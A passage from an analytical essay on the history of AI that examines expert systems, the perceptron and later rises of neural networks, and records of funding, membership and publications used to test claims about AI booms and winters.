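Most of the methods predated the 1980s. DENDRAL dates from 1965, and MYCIN had its rules, backward chaining and certainty factors by the mid-1970s. *A Natural History of Expert Systems* (1989) dates expert systems as a distinct line of work to around the late 1970s. XCON's language came out of research at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s. Researchers improved the tools in the 1980s, with better shells and ways of organising large sets of rules, but a programmer who had worked on MYCIN would have understood most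 of the systems that companies bought ten years later.

Progress on one task also did little to help with others. XCON's rules could not be used to diagnose meningitis, and a company with a good system for loans had to start almost from scratch to build one for insurance claims. The number of systems could therefore grow quickly without machines becoming much more capable in general. The strongest evidence for rapid progress is XCON's improvement, but that covers a single task at one company. Most of the published systems have no comparable record of accuracy over time.

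Today's leading AI systems owe little to work on expert systems. *Where In the World Are Rules-Based Expert Systems* (Harmon, 2017) reports that by the end of the 1980s most AI researchers had shifted their focus from rules to approaches that offered better chances of learning. Feigenbaum's belief that a capable program needs a great deal of knowledge has held up well, since large language models contain far more of it than any expert system did. They get it by training on text, so nobody has to write it down as rules.

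## The three rises of neural networks

A neural network learns its weights from examples, so it doesn't need the interviews and rule-writing that made expert systems expensive. Neural networks are older than expert systems, and researchers have become enthusiastic about them three times: in the years after 1958, in the mid-1980s, and from 2006. The first two rises ended in disappointment, and the third is still going.

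### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted to explain how a brain learns to recognise things. Rosenblatt (1958) announced in the laboratory's magazine that a machine would soon perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control".

His perceptron had three sets of units. Light sensors sent signals through random wiring to association units, each of which switched on if its total input was high enough. The active association units then sent weighted signals to a response unit, and the sign of the total determined the answer. In the training procedure he later settled on, a person corrected the machine only when it was wrong, and each correction changed the weights of the active association units.

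Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each answer, trained to tell squares from circles on 100 examples of each, should recognise a figure it had already seen 92 percent of the time and a new one 85 percent of the time. The second figure mattered more, because a machine that only looked for exact matches would have to guess at new shapes. He reported that simulations on an IBM computer had confirmed the theory's main predictions. But he admitted that, without a trainer, the perceptrons he had analysed so far drifted toward giving the same answer to everything, which is hard to reconcile with his opening promise.

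In a passage that the Open University reproduces, the New York Times reported that the Navy, which was paying for the work, expected a computer that could walk, talk, make copies of itself and "be conscious of its existence". The article said that later machines would call out people's names and translate speech instantly.

The machine that Rosenblatt's team demonstrated in June 1960, the Mark I, was much more modest. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1960) lists 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units, which is fewer units and more outputs than IEEE Spectrum describes. After seeing each letter of the alphabet 40 times in one typeface, the machine identified all 26 correctly. When the researchers added letters in other typefaces, it was right 79 percent of the time. To simulate a careless trainer, they also taught it to tell E from X while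 giving it the wrong correction 30 percent of the time. It needed somewhat longer training than usual but then made no mistakes. Rosenblatt said that the Mark I could do only the simplest recognition tasks and was interesting for its principles rather than its performance.

Other early networks also coped well with faults. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) quotes Bernard Widrow of Stanford, whose group finished a machine called Madaline I the night before a meeting. The machine performed well the next day, and the group later discovered that about a quarter of its circuitry was defective.

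### Why one layer of weights fails

Rosenblatt's group had a proof that a large enough perceptron would eventually learn the right response to every pattern it was trained on. But a single layer of weights cannot learn some simple rules. The standard example is exclusive-or, where a unit with two inputs should switch on if exactly one of them is on.

Call the weights w₁ and w₂. The unit adds the weights of whichever inputs are on, and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold t. The four possible cases then require:

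- Neither input on: the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t is at least 0
- Only the first on: w₁ is greater than t
- Only the second on: w₂ is greater than t
- Both on: the unit must stay off, so w₁ + w₂ is no greater than t

If each weight is greater than t, and t is not negative, then their sum is also greater than t. This contradicts the last case, so no choice of weights works. On a graph, the two "on" cases are at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line can separate them from the other two corners.

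A middle layer of two hidden units solves the problem. One switches on if at least one input is on, the other only if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. A person can set these weights by hand, but in the 1960s nobody had a good way for a machine to learn them.

The Mark I Perceptron had a middle layer of association units that did not learn. It could have solved the two-input exclusive-or problem if its random wiring had happened to supply suitable units. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026) repeats the common but mistaken claim that the machine could never solve exclusive-or.

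Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, *Perceptrons*, made a stronger argument about larger pictures. They proved that a perceptron can determine whether the number of lit points in a picture is odd or even only if at least one association unit takes input from every point. Exclusive-or is the two-point version of this task. The Mark I's 512 association units received only about 16 connections each on average, because each of its 400 sensors had 20 outgoing connections. Minsky and Papert also proved that, to determine whether a figure is all in one piece, a perceptron needs units that take input from more and more points as the picture grows. These results were damaging because the perceptron's appeal was that many simple units, each taking input from a small part of a picture, could together classify the whole.

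The proofs did not cover networks whose middle layers also learn. Minsky and Papert offered only their judgement that the extension to such networks would be sterile.

### Whether the book ended the first rise

The usual story is that *Perceptrons* ended research on neural networks. IISc Connect writes that it triggered the first AI winter, and Minsky told the New Yorker in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those".

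For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed people involved and found that most of the researchers had left the field before the book came out. Widrow's group had moved on to using its learning rule in antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when the money for its machine ran out in 1966, and turned to robots based on symbolic AI. Researchers had known extra layers would help but had failed to find a good way to train them.

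Of the three main groups, only Rosenblatt's was still building perceptrons in 1969. He was working on one called Tobermory, which he hoped would see, hear and speak, but he was short of money. Marvin Denicoff, who had worked at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book appeared. The Navy could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's research agency, which could spend millions, had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

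This timing is strong evidence against the book being the main cause. But Minsky and Papert's arguments had been circulating since the mid-1960s and may have helped drive researchers out of the field. Olazaran calls the book the "last push" in closing a dispute that was already going against neural networks.

The book probably had more effect on the years that followed. Readers took its proofs about the limits of networks with one layer of weights to apply to all neural networks. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in a 1970 review that the abilities of more complex perceptrons were mostly unexplored, but few people were left to explore them. By the 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM, AI textbooks had stopped discussing neural networks.

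Papert (1988) objected that the standard history had given him a role in a fairy tale. He said that more than half of *Perceptrons*, his book with Minsky, was about surprising things that perceptrons could do. Neural networks had come back by then, and Olazaran points out that this gave Minsky and Papert a reason to play down their part in the earlier decline.

In a 1996 article, the sociologist Olazaran argued that the official version of the dispute was a product of symbolic AI's rise and its need for legitimacy. He holds that one side's technical superiority never settles a scientific controversy by itself. But his own evidence suggests that the technical problem mattered a great deal in this one. Even without the book, Rosenblatt would have had no way to train the middle layer, and he probably would not have had much more money.

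Research also continued in the 1970s. Olazaran lists about a dozen people who kept working, many of them in Europe and Japan, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Amari and Fukushima in Japan. They mostly worked closer to neuroscience and psychology than to AI. A 1973 British government report covered computer models of the nervous system as extensively as symbolic AI.

### The revival of the 1980s

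The second rise began around 1985. Researchers now had backpropagation, which could train hidden layers, and computers fast enough to use it on small problems. Liu estimates that researchers could train networks with about 10,000 weights and four layers.

Olazaran adds that symbolic AI was having trouble modelling some mental abilities, and that computer designers were becoming interested in parallel machines. A group around Rumelhart in San Diego used both points to argue for neural networks. The Office of Naval Research, which had paid for the perceptron, supported this group too, when nobody was sure its work would produce useful results.

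The group's supporters largely promised a better theory of the mind. Some expected networks to replace symbolic models of thought altogether. Critics replied that networks would at most explain how brains carry out symbolic programs. The philosopher Andy Clark took a middle position, arguing that networks suit quick recognition while symbols suit step-by-step deduction. Kohonen's "phonetic typewriter" combined the two, using a network to identify speech sounds and rules to process the results.

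The best practical result was a machine for reading cheques. LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories had begun by reading single digits from postal codes, but the digits on a cheque often touch, so a program has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Their system tried many ways of cutting the amount into pieces, used a convolutional network to score the pieces, and chose the sequence with the best total score. They trained the parts of the system together to read the whole amount correctly, rather than each digit separately.

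Banks wanted a machine that could read at least half of all cheques with no more than 1 percent errors, leaving the rest to people. In a test on 646 business cheques with printed amounts, the system read 82 percent correctly, misread 1 percent and rejected the others. NCR built it into commercial machines in 1996, and in 1998 the system's designers reported that it was reading several million cheques a day. LeCun has since said that it was reading more than 10 percent of all American cheques by the late 1990s.

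No perceptron had been in everyday use like this. But it was one narrow task, and it came a decade after the revival began, so if we date progress by when machines became useful, this advance belongs to the 1990s.

### Why networks lost favour again

Liu finds the next decline strange because nobody fought over it. There was no equivalent of *Perceptrons*, and the field shrank between 1990 and 2010. 1990 seems too early a start, since Communications of the ACM describes a flurry of interest in neural networks in the mid-1990s, but they were clearly out of fashion by 2000.

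A large part of the reason was a better rival, the support vector machine, which also came from Bell Laboratories. Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues developed it there in the early 1990s. Given examples of two categories, it finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. If no straight boundary exists, it works as if it had extra inputs calculated from the original ones. For exclusive-or, the only extra input it needs is the product of the two original inputs, x₁x₂. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two answers. A mathematical shortcut called a kernel gives the same result without calculating each extra input, even if there are millions of them.

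Support vector machines had several advantages over neural networks. Their training problem has a single best solution that the program can reliably find, whereas a network's final weights depend on its random starting weights. They also had a respectable theory behind them and fewer settings to adjust, and they did well with a few thousand examples. On a standard collection of handwritten digits in 1998, the best support vector machine misread 0.8 percent, against 0.7 percent for the best convolutional network. Most researchers didn't think this small difference justified the extra trouble of using a network.

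In 1995 Vapnik and Larry Jackel, a manager at Bell Laboratories, each made a bet with the other and lost. Vapnik bet a dinner that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks like those of 1995. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why large networks worked as well as they did.

Networks also had technical problems. The error signal faded as it passed back through the layers, so most people used only one or two hidden layers, and a network that shallow had little advantage over a support vector machine. Datasets were small, so a large network could memorise its examples instead of learning general patterns. Peter Norvig, in an interview that Liu quotes, remembered researchers discussing what to change for the sake of a single digit, such as sample number 347. Computers were also slow. LeCun's 1989 digit network took about three days to train, so trying a hundred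 variations one after another would have taken most of a year.

Once networks were unfashionable, good results did less to help them. Norvig's interviewer recalled Daphne Koller, a leading AI researcher, telling him around 2003 that the best handwriting systems were neural networks, but that they were too ad hoc to be worth focusing on. Hinton told VentureBeat that as recently as 2007 "it wasn't appropriate to have two papers on deep learning at a conference". In early 2012 LeCun withdrew a paper from the main computer-vision conference after poor reviews, although by his account it beat every published result on three standard tests. But the same conference accepted a paper by Dan Cireşan and colleagues in which convolutional networks improved on the best results for several sets of images.

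Fewer grants also meant fewer places for graduate students, as Communications of the ACM reports for AI research in general. AT&T, which owned Bell Laboratories, split into three companies, scattering the people who had built the cheque reader.

### Deep learning

The third rise began with a way around the fading error signal. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a method for training a deep network one layer at a time. The first hidden layer learns to model the data without labels, using a simplified Boltzmann machine. The program then fixes that layer's weights, uses its outputs as the data for the next layer, and repeats the process for each layer after that. Once every layer responds to useful features, the program adjusts the whole network using labelled examples. On handwritten digits the method had an error rate of 1.25 percent, against 1.4 percent for a support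 vector machine. Neither method had built-in knowledge of images.

This method, called pre-training, improved digit recognition only modestly, but it persuaded some researchers that deep networks could be trained at all. Speech recognition provided stronger evidence. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a few months on a project at Microsoft and, according to Communications of the ACM, matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. Google soon put the same approach on Android phones.

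Computer vision followed in 2012, when Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. Fei-Fei Li had begun collecting the ImageNet pictures in 2006, with hardly any support, she says. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and an error meant that all five were wrong. AlexNet won with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against the runner-up's 26.2. It averaged the answers of several networks, but a single one had an error rate of about 18 percent and would still have won easily.

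AlexNet was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, like the one LeCun had built for postal codes 23 years earlier. The main difference between them was size:

| | LeCun's digit network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training pictures | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
| Picture size | 16 × 16, greyscale | 224 × 224, colour |
| Adjustable parameters | 9,760 | About 60 million |
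| Hardware | One workstation | Two graphics processors made for video games |
| Training time | About 3 days | 5 to 6 days |

AlexNet also had better methods. Its designers replaced the S-shaped curve with the rectified linear unit, which let a smaller test network reach the same training error six times faster. They used dropout to keep the network from memorising its examples, and enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of its pictures. They wrote software that split one network between two processors.

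The network that became the third rise's most famous success did not use pre-training, the technique that had begun the rise. It could start from random weights because it had over a million labelled pictures to learn from and its units passed back a stronger error signal.

By 2013, Hinton said, nearly all computer-vision research had switched to neural networks. Translation followed in 2014, sooner than he had expected, and most language research switched after the transformer appeared in 2017. As of late 2026, the leading programs for recognising speech, translating, producing pictures and conversing are all deep networks, and nearly all of them learn by backpropagation. Critics have expected progress to stall. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in 2012 that Hinton had built a better ladder, but that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. In March 2022, eight months before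 ChatGPT was released, Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall.

### Two accounts of the delay

Twenty-six years passed between the backpropagation paper and AlexNet. The simplest explanation is that computers weren't yet powerful enough to make the ideas work. Hinton, who worked on both, told VentureBeat that deep learning's success was "all on the back of the progress in computer hardware".

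Norvig also thinks computing power made the biggest difference. In about 1981, as a graduate student at Berkeley, he heard Hinton speak and built a network with friends. It learned exclusive-or, but on its first real problem it ran for a night and another day without settling on an answer, so they went back to knowledge-based systems. He thinks a modern computer would probably have finished in five seconds. But if he has the date right, this was five years before the backpropagation paper, and the students may have had a poor training method as well as a slow machine. Minsky had given up on building networks much earlier, in the 1950s, because he decided that either the idea was bad or it would take thousands or millions of neurons, which he couldn't afford.

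The essayist Gwern gives a version of this explanation in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, arguing that with the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive results years earlier on the supercomputers of the time. But finding those techniques took many failed experiments, which nobody would pay to run on a supercomputer. Researchers had to wait until a single cheap graphics processor was enough for trial and error. Until then, networks looked worse than they were, because methods with built-in human knowledge usually perform better when data and computing power are scarce. Gwern concludes that inventing backpropagation or convolutional networks earlier would have made little difference.

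The alternative account is that missing methods and wrong beliefs also held networks back. Many researchers started their networks with badly scaled random weights, which made the signals shrink or grow from layer to layer. A simple formula for choosing better weights became popular only after 2010. Many researchers also worried that large networks would get stuck at poor solutions, but this turned out to matter much less than they expected.

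Gwern agrees that the methods were missing and explains why. The two accounts differ on whether more researchers, or more open-minded ones, could have found those methods sooner.

A 2010 experiment supports the emphasis on computers. Cireşan and his colleagues, in Schmidhuber's group, trained an ordinary network with several hidden layers on a collection of handwritten digits. They used plain backpropagation, much as Rumelhart had in 1986, without any pre-training. They ran the training on a graphics processor, with a constant supply of slightly distorted digits. The error rate was 0.35 percent, lower than any earlier published result on that collection.

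The rectified linear unit is evidence for the other side. If computers double in speed every 18 months, training six times faster is equivalent to nearly four years of hardware progress. The function was published in 1969 and takes less arithmetic than the S-shaped curve. Gwern could answer that nobody knew it mattered until they had run the experiments, but computers in the 1990s were fast enough to compare two functions on a small network. The cheque reader also came from trial and error on slow machines, so people who kept experimenting did find things that worked.

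Neither account includes much about data. AlexNet needed more than a million labelled pictures, which Li's team could collect only because people had put enormous numbers of photographs on the web. The same network on the same processors would not have learned anything remarkable from LeCun's 7,291 digits.

Dean dates sufficiently powerful computers to about 2008. Neural networks caught up in speech in 2009 and won in vision in 2012, so disbelief can't have delayed them by more than about four years after the computers were ready. It may have held them back more in the decade before that, when few people were looking for better methods. Even so, the lack of powerful enough computers probably explains most of the 26 years, and methods and data explain much of the rest.

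The view that modern neural networks inherited their methods from the 1980s is at least half right for image recognition. AlexNet used a basic structure and training method from the 1980s, but it also depended heavily on modern hardware and data and included techniques that nobody was using in 1989.

### Whether this is a cycle

The three rises began in 1958, about 1985, and sometime between 2006 and 2012, which fits quite well with Poggio's idea that interest comes in waves every 25 years. But three rises give only two intervals, too few to establish a pattern, and the causes were different each time. The first rise stopped because nobody could train a middle layer and funding went elsewhere. In the second, networks could learn, but a rival method did about as well with less trouble.

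Attention to neural networks can fairly be called cyclical, but each rise started from a higher level of capability than the one before. Telephone systems were still using Widrow's learning rule from the first rise when the second began. Banks kept using the cheque reader after researchers had lost interest, and backpropagation and convolutional networks were ready to use when the third rise came.

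The rises have also become longer. The first lasted about seven years, if it ended when the main groups turned to other work around 1965, and the second lasted about ten. The third has lasted 14 years if it began with AlexNet, or 20 if it began with pre-training. That doesn't guarantee that it will continue, but a collapse in funding would not make the existing systems stop working, and far more people depend on them than ever depended on a cheque reader.

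## Funding, membership and publication records

Histories of expert systems and neural networks rely heavily on people's memories, and researchers who lose a grant may remember it as the end of an era. Professional associations kept membership figures and accounts at the time, and anyone can count published papers. These records can help check when the booms and winters happened, and whether research slowed or only the money and attention did. They fit the usual story much better for the late 1980s than for the 1970s.

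### The case for a winter in the 1970s

Many accounts date a first AI winter to about 1974–1980 and begin it with a report by Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the report and published it in 1973. Lighthill divided the field into industrial automation, computer models of the brain, and ambitious projects, such as intelligent robots, meant to unite the other two in a new science of machine intelligence. He supported work in the first two areas but thought the ambitious projects had fallen far short of their promises and should not get more money.

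His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten choices at each step has 1,000 possible three-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans, so a search that works on a table of toy blocks can fail in an ordinary kitchen. A faster computer helps little, because one with ten times the speed can look only one step further ahead. McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised this problem from the beginning. They had, and they used rules of thumb to avoid searching everything, but those rules worked only in some cases. During the 1970s researchers also found that many of AI's central problems belonged to a class for which no known method is always fast.

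British support for AI then collapsed. By the usual account, research continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex, until the government's Alvey programme brought new money in 1983.

American researchers depended on DARPA, called ARPA until 1972. In the 1960s it reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, and it gave the money without formal competition or promised results. Congress then restricted the agency to research with a direct military purpose, though historians give different dates for this, from 1969 to 1973. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled hearing that people at DARPA wanted to teach some researchers a lesson by cutting their "two-million-dollar-a-year contracts" to almost nothing. By another account, DARPA felt cheated because a Carnegie Mellon speech recogniser understood words only in certain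 orders, and in 1974 the agency cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. The date is doubtful, since Carnegie Mellon was still demonstrating systems from that programme in 1976.

Some laboratories almost certainly lost a lot of money. But most accounts of these losses come from people at the laboratories that had received the most funding, who were also the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches.

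### What the membership figures show

The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI research grew steadily through the 1970s. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI, founded in 1966. It had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500.

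SIGART's membership grew about 23 percent a year from 1973 to 1978, compared with about 19 percent a year from 1969 to 1973. It also grew much faster than the ACM as a whole, which expanded by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

Other records show the same trend. The field's main international conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977, compared with about ten people at the start of the Dartmouth meeting. In Google's database of digitised books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980, after its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, a period most histories treat as a golden age. Communications of the ACM reports that Haigh also found seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and that the ACM's 1978 model curriculum for undergraduates recommended an elective course in AI.

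Membership is a weak measure of research, because people could join SIGART just to read its bulletin. Computer science as a whole was also expanding. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, a rise of about 20 percent a year. SIGART's membership grew at about the same rate from 1969 to 1978, so AI may have grown only as fast as the rest of the subject.

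Haigh also doubts that Lighthill's report caused a general loss of funding. The Science Research Council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. Haigh finds it unclear how an attack on one controversial laboratory could have led to cuts around the world, or whether it did. In the United States, Congress worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, and that concern would have affected AI researchers whatever Lighthill had written.

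Haigh and the people who remember a winter can both be right, because a few leading laboratories can lose money while the field around them grows. Membership figures can't show how much that loss mattered. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute still dominated the 1977 conference, and cuts at those places could have delayed important work even as hundreds of new people joined SIGART. Haigh's evidence is strong that AI research as a whole didn't shrink in the 1970s. It also makes the growth of the 1980s look less like a fresh start, because the number of people interested in AI had nearly tripled before most companies had heard of expert systems.

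### The panel that made "AI winter" famous

In 1979 a group of researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which soon replaced SIGART as the centre of the field. Its 1984 annual conference included the panel at which Drew McDermott described his worst case. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) gives the transcript, which differs from the way people often tell the story. McDermott said that "some" were already calling the scenario an AI winter, so he did not claim to have invented the term. He thought that neither the worst case nor a milder version was very likely, but wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public to make sure that neither happened. Minsky was not one of the speakers, though some accounts credit him with the warning.

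Roger Schank of Yale was the most worried person on the panel. He expected trouble to come from large companies, many of which were staffing new AI groups with people who had little training in the subject, and he thought the press and the public hardly mattered. When those groups produced less than expected, he said, company presidents would complain to officials at the top of the Defense Department, well above the people who ran AI programmes.

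Schank was equally worried about what the boom was doing to research. Someone from DARPA had told him that the agency had more money than researchers to fund, and that it could not raise academic salaries to attract more. Young people were joining start-ups because it was easier than building up a university laboratory. He feared that newcomers would think a doctorate meant "building another expert system". If he was right, the best-funded years were not especially good for new ideas.

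Ron Ohlander of DARPA was more confident. The Army, Navy and Air Force were all starting AI laboratories or research programmes, and he thought the people in charge understood what the technology could do. He said government funding was hard to start but, once started, was likely to continue for some time.

Schank's forecast held up better than Ohlander's. DARPA cut its AI spending sharply from about 1987, only three years after the forecast. Schank's explanation is harder to confirm. Budget cuts, failed military projects and a new head of DARPA's computing office who disliked expert systems all contributed, and complaints from company presidents may have had little to do with it.

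### The bust in AAAI's accounts

Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM. By 2010, the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in English-language books less than a third as often as at its peak. Haigh calls this two-decade slump the real AI winter.

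AAAI's accounts show what kind of slump it was. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, recalls that the expert-systems boom brought in substantial income from conferences, trade shows and magazine advertising. The association had about 13,000 members in 1990. Three years later, in minutes that AAAI (1993) published, its treasurer reported that income from exhibits had "plummeted" because industry had turned to other areas, and that membership had been falling for two years. The audited accounts give the amounts:

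| Source of income | 1989 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference exhibits | $515,600 | $273,000 | −47% |
| Conference tutorials | $671,549 | $245,746 | −63% |
| Conference technical programme | $714,624 | $464,521 | −35% |
| Magazine | $187,729 | $73,415 | −61% |
| Membership dues | $470,651 | $446,031 | −5% |

The conference figures exaggerate the fall, because in 1989 AAAI held its meeting jointly with the international conference and attracted a larger crowd. Magazine income and membership dues, which don't have this problem, fell by different amounts. Magazine income, which included advertising, fell by more than half, while dues fell by only 5 percent. Dues only roughly track membership, since some people paid for several years at once. Still, companies with something to sell seem to have left much faster than people who wanted to follow the research.

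The fall in exhibits also hurt AAAI more than the table shows. After expenses, exhibits brought in about $386,000 in 1989 and $11,000 in 1992. AAAI could cope because it had saved much of what it made during the boom. In 1992 it earned more from investments than from members' dues, and it was still giving out travel scholarships and workshop grants.

Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, remembers 1993 to 1995 as a time when the euphoria had gone and people still worried about an AI winter. But Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that many established professors left for other fields. AI had only recently become a standard part of a computing degree. In 1991, well into the slump, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society listed AI and robotics among ten subjects that every computer science student should study, though they allotted them only nine hours of lectures.

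The slump may also have been largely American and British. In South Korea, AI funding and the number of AI publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Most histories in English leave such countries out, and so do the English-language books in Google's database.

### Counting papers

Counts of papers come closer to measuring research than trade-show income does, but the results depend on which papers someone counts.

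The number of papers about AI programming languages, such as Lisp and Prolog, rose from 8 in 1980 to 242 in 1986, doubling about every 15 months. This rise closely matches the expert-systems boom, but it would be strong evidence for the 1980s only if the number of papers measured progress. Almost any increase from eight papers would also look large. Few AI researchers now use either language, so much of that work had little effect on later systems. The count mainly shows that researchers wrote about the tools companies were buying.

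*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Karen Hao, MIT Technology Review, 2019) uses a much larger sample. Hao tracked how often particular words appeared in the abstracts of every paper posted up to November 2018 in the AI section of arXiv, an online research archive. Words connected with hand-written knowledge, such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule", declined the most, while "data", "network" and "performance" rose. She found a shift toward machine learning in the late 1990s and early 2000s, growing interest in neural networks from the early 2010s, and then a rise in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward.

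This is good evidence that research changed direction during the slump, when the public was paying little attention. We can't use it to compare that period with the 1980s, because the archive's AI section begins in 1993. The section has few papers from its early years, and they came from people who were unusually quick to put their work online. Word counts are also crude, since someone training a neural network may write about a "learning rule" that has nothing to do with expert systems.

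Hao's article also cites the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said the leading technique changed each decade: neural networks in the 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. He expected another change in the 2020s, but the leading systems are still neural networks.

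*Neurons Spike Back* (Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières, 2018) covers a longer period. It compares how often publications in Web of Science, a large index of academic journals, cited the main symbolic and neural-network researchers. Symbolic researchers led from about the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural-network researchers led afterwards. By this measure, the 1980s were the last full decade of symbolic AI's dominance, although the neural-network papers now cited most also date from that decade. Citations record which earlier work researchers were using, and the work of the late 1980s took several years to have much effect on them.

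infoDOCKET's *Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Releases AI Index 2019 Report* (2019) reports that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by more than 300 percent between 1998 and 2018, or about 7 percent a year. Conference attendance was near its lowest point in 1998, so research output was probably growing for much of the period when the AI label was out of favour. By 2018, AI accounted for 3 percent of all peer-reviewed journal papers and 9 percent of published conference papers.

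### The scale of the present boom

Conferences on machine learning grew several times over between 2012 and 2018, while those on symbolic reasoning grew little, according to AI Index (2018). NeurIPS, the main conference on neural networks, expected 13,500 people in 2019, more than nine times its 2012 attendance. AAAI's conference has also recovered. An interviewer for the publisher Naylor put attendance at the 2026 conference in Singapore at 10,000, not far below the association's membership in 1990.

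Investment has grown even faster. Venture capital funding for American AI start-ups rose 4.5-fold from 2013 to 2017, while funding for all start-ups doubled. The largest sums now come from companies building data centres. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending that year, up from $410 billion in 2025.

The four companies will spend about $2 billion a day. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, the largest American AI effort of the 1980s, spent about $1 billion over ten years, which is less than the companies will spend in two days, even after adjusting for inflation.

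The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 1980s. Some of the $725 billion will pay for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and much of the rest will go to running existing models for customers rather than developing new ones, while DARPA's money went mostly to research and prototypes. But removing nine tenths of the companies' spending would still leave about $200 million a day.

AI funding is far higher in the 2020s than it was in the 1980s, but funding is not a good measure of progress. The cost of training a leading model has risen enormously, so companies may be paying more for each improvement than they used to. They may also be spending heavily because they expect future progress, as companies did in 1985.

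### What the records leave out

Anyone counting AI research has to decide what to call AI, and researchers changed the label to suit the times. ARPA treated its 1970s speech recognition programme as AI, while IBM did not use the term for Jelinek's work on the same problem. A count based on the label would include ARPA's programme, which disappointed the agency, and omit IBM's work, whose methods most of the field later adopted.

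Buchanan recalls that when the founders of AAAI met in 1979, before the boom, the name "artificial intelligence" was already controversial among researchers and inflammatory to some people outside the field. They kept it because they could not agree on anything better. After the bust, many researchers said that they worked on machine learning, pattern recognition or informatics. John Markoff wrote in the New York Times in 2005 that some had avoided the term for fear of seeming like "wild-eyed dreamers". When the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee in 2011, few were interested. Changes of name therefore explain part of the fall in mentions of AI and part of the recovery, because people now use "AI" for neural networks that their builders once called something else.

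The larger problem is that papers, members and dollars show how much effort went into the field and how much attention it received, but not what came of it. Researchers did important work in the years that people call winters:

| Date | Work | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Minsky's frames | Organised knowledge about typical objects and situations, with default values |
| 1976 | Harpy, at Carnegie Mellon | Recognised connected speech using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words |
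| 1992 | TD-Gammon | Learned to play backgammon nearly as well as the best people |
| 1995 | AdaBoost | Combined many weak rules into an accurate one, and later found faces in photographs |
| 1997 | LSTM | Let neural networks remember information over long sequences |
| 2001 | Random forests | Made predictions by combining the votes of many decision trees |
| 2002 | Roomba | Cleaned floors in ordinary homes, without a map |
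| 2005 | Stanley, at Stanford | Drove itself 132 miles across a desert to win a DARPA race |
| 2006 | Layer-by-layer pre-training | Persuaded some researchers that deep networks could be trained |

A list like this shows that research continued after the money stopped. It can't show that research went faster during the winters than in the booms, because anyone could make an equally good list for the 1980s. Most of these projects also cost little compared with Strategic Computing. A small group with ordinary computers could invent random forests, and TD-Gammon was largely the work of one person at IBM.

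Haigh argues that AI became more interesting once people stopped caring about it. Researchers had lost faith in the previously dominant methods, which left room for methods based on probability, robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, and programs that improved by imitating evolution. By the early 2010s, researchers were spread across about a dozen conferences instead of two. Some of the new approaches produced little, and grants were harder to get. But professors with permanent jobs could keep working on unfashionable problems, and computers became cheaper every year regardless of AI funding.

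## Measured performance, and what produced it

Testing whether AI performance improved fastest in the 1980s requires scores on the same task from the 1970s to the present, because budgets and membership lists show only how much effort went into the field. Very few tasks have such scores. Chess has the longest record. The records for Go and speech recognition have more gaps, and the broad measures that people quote in 2026 cover only a few years.

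### Chess and Go

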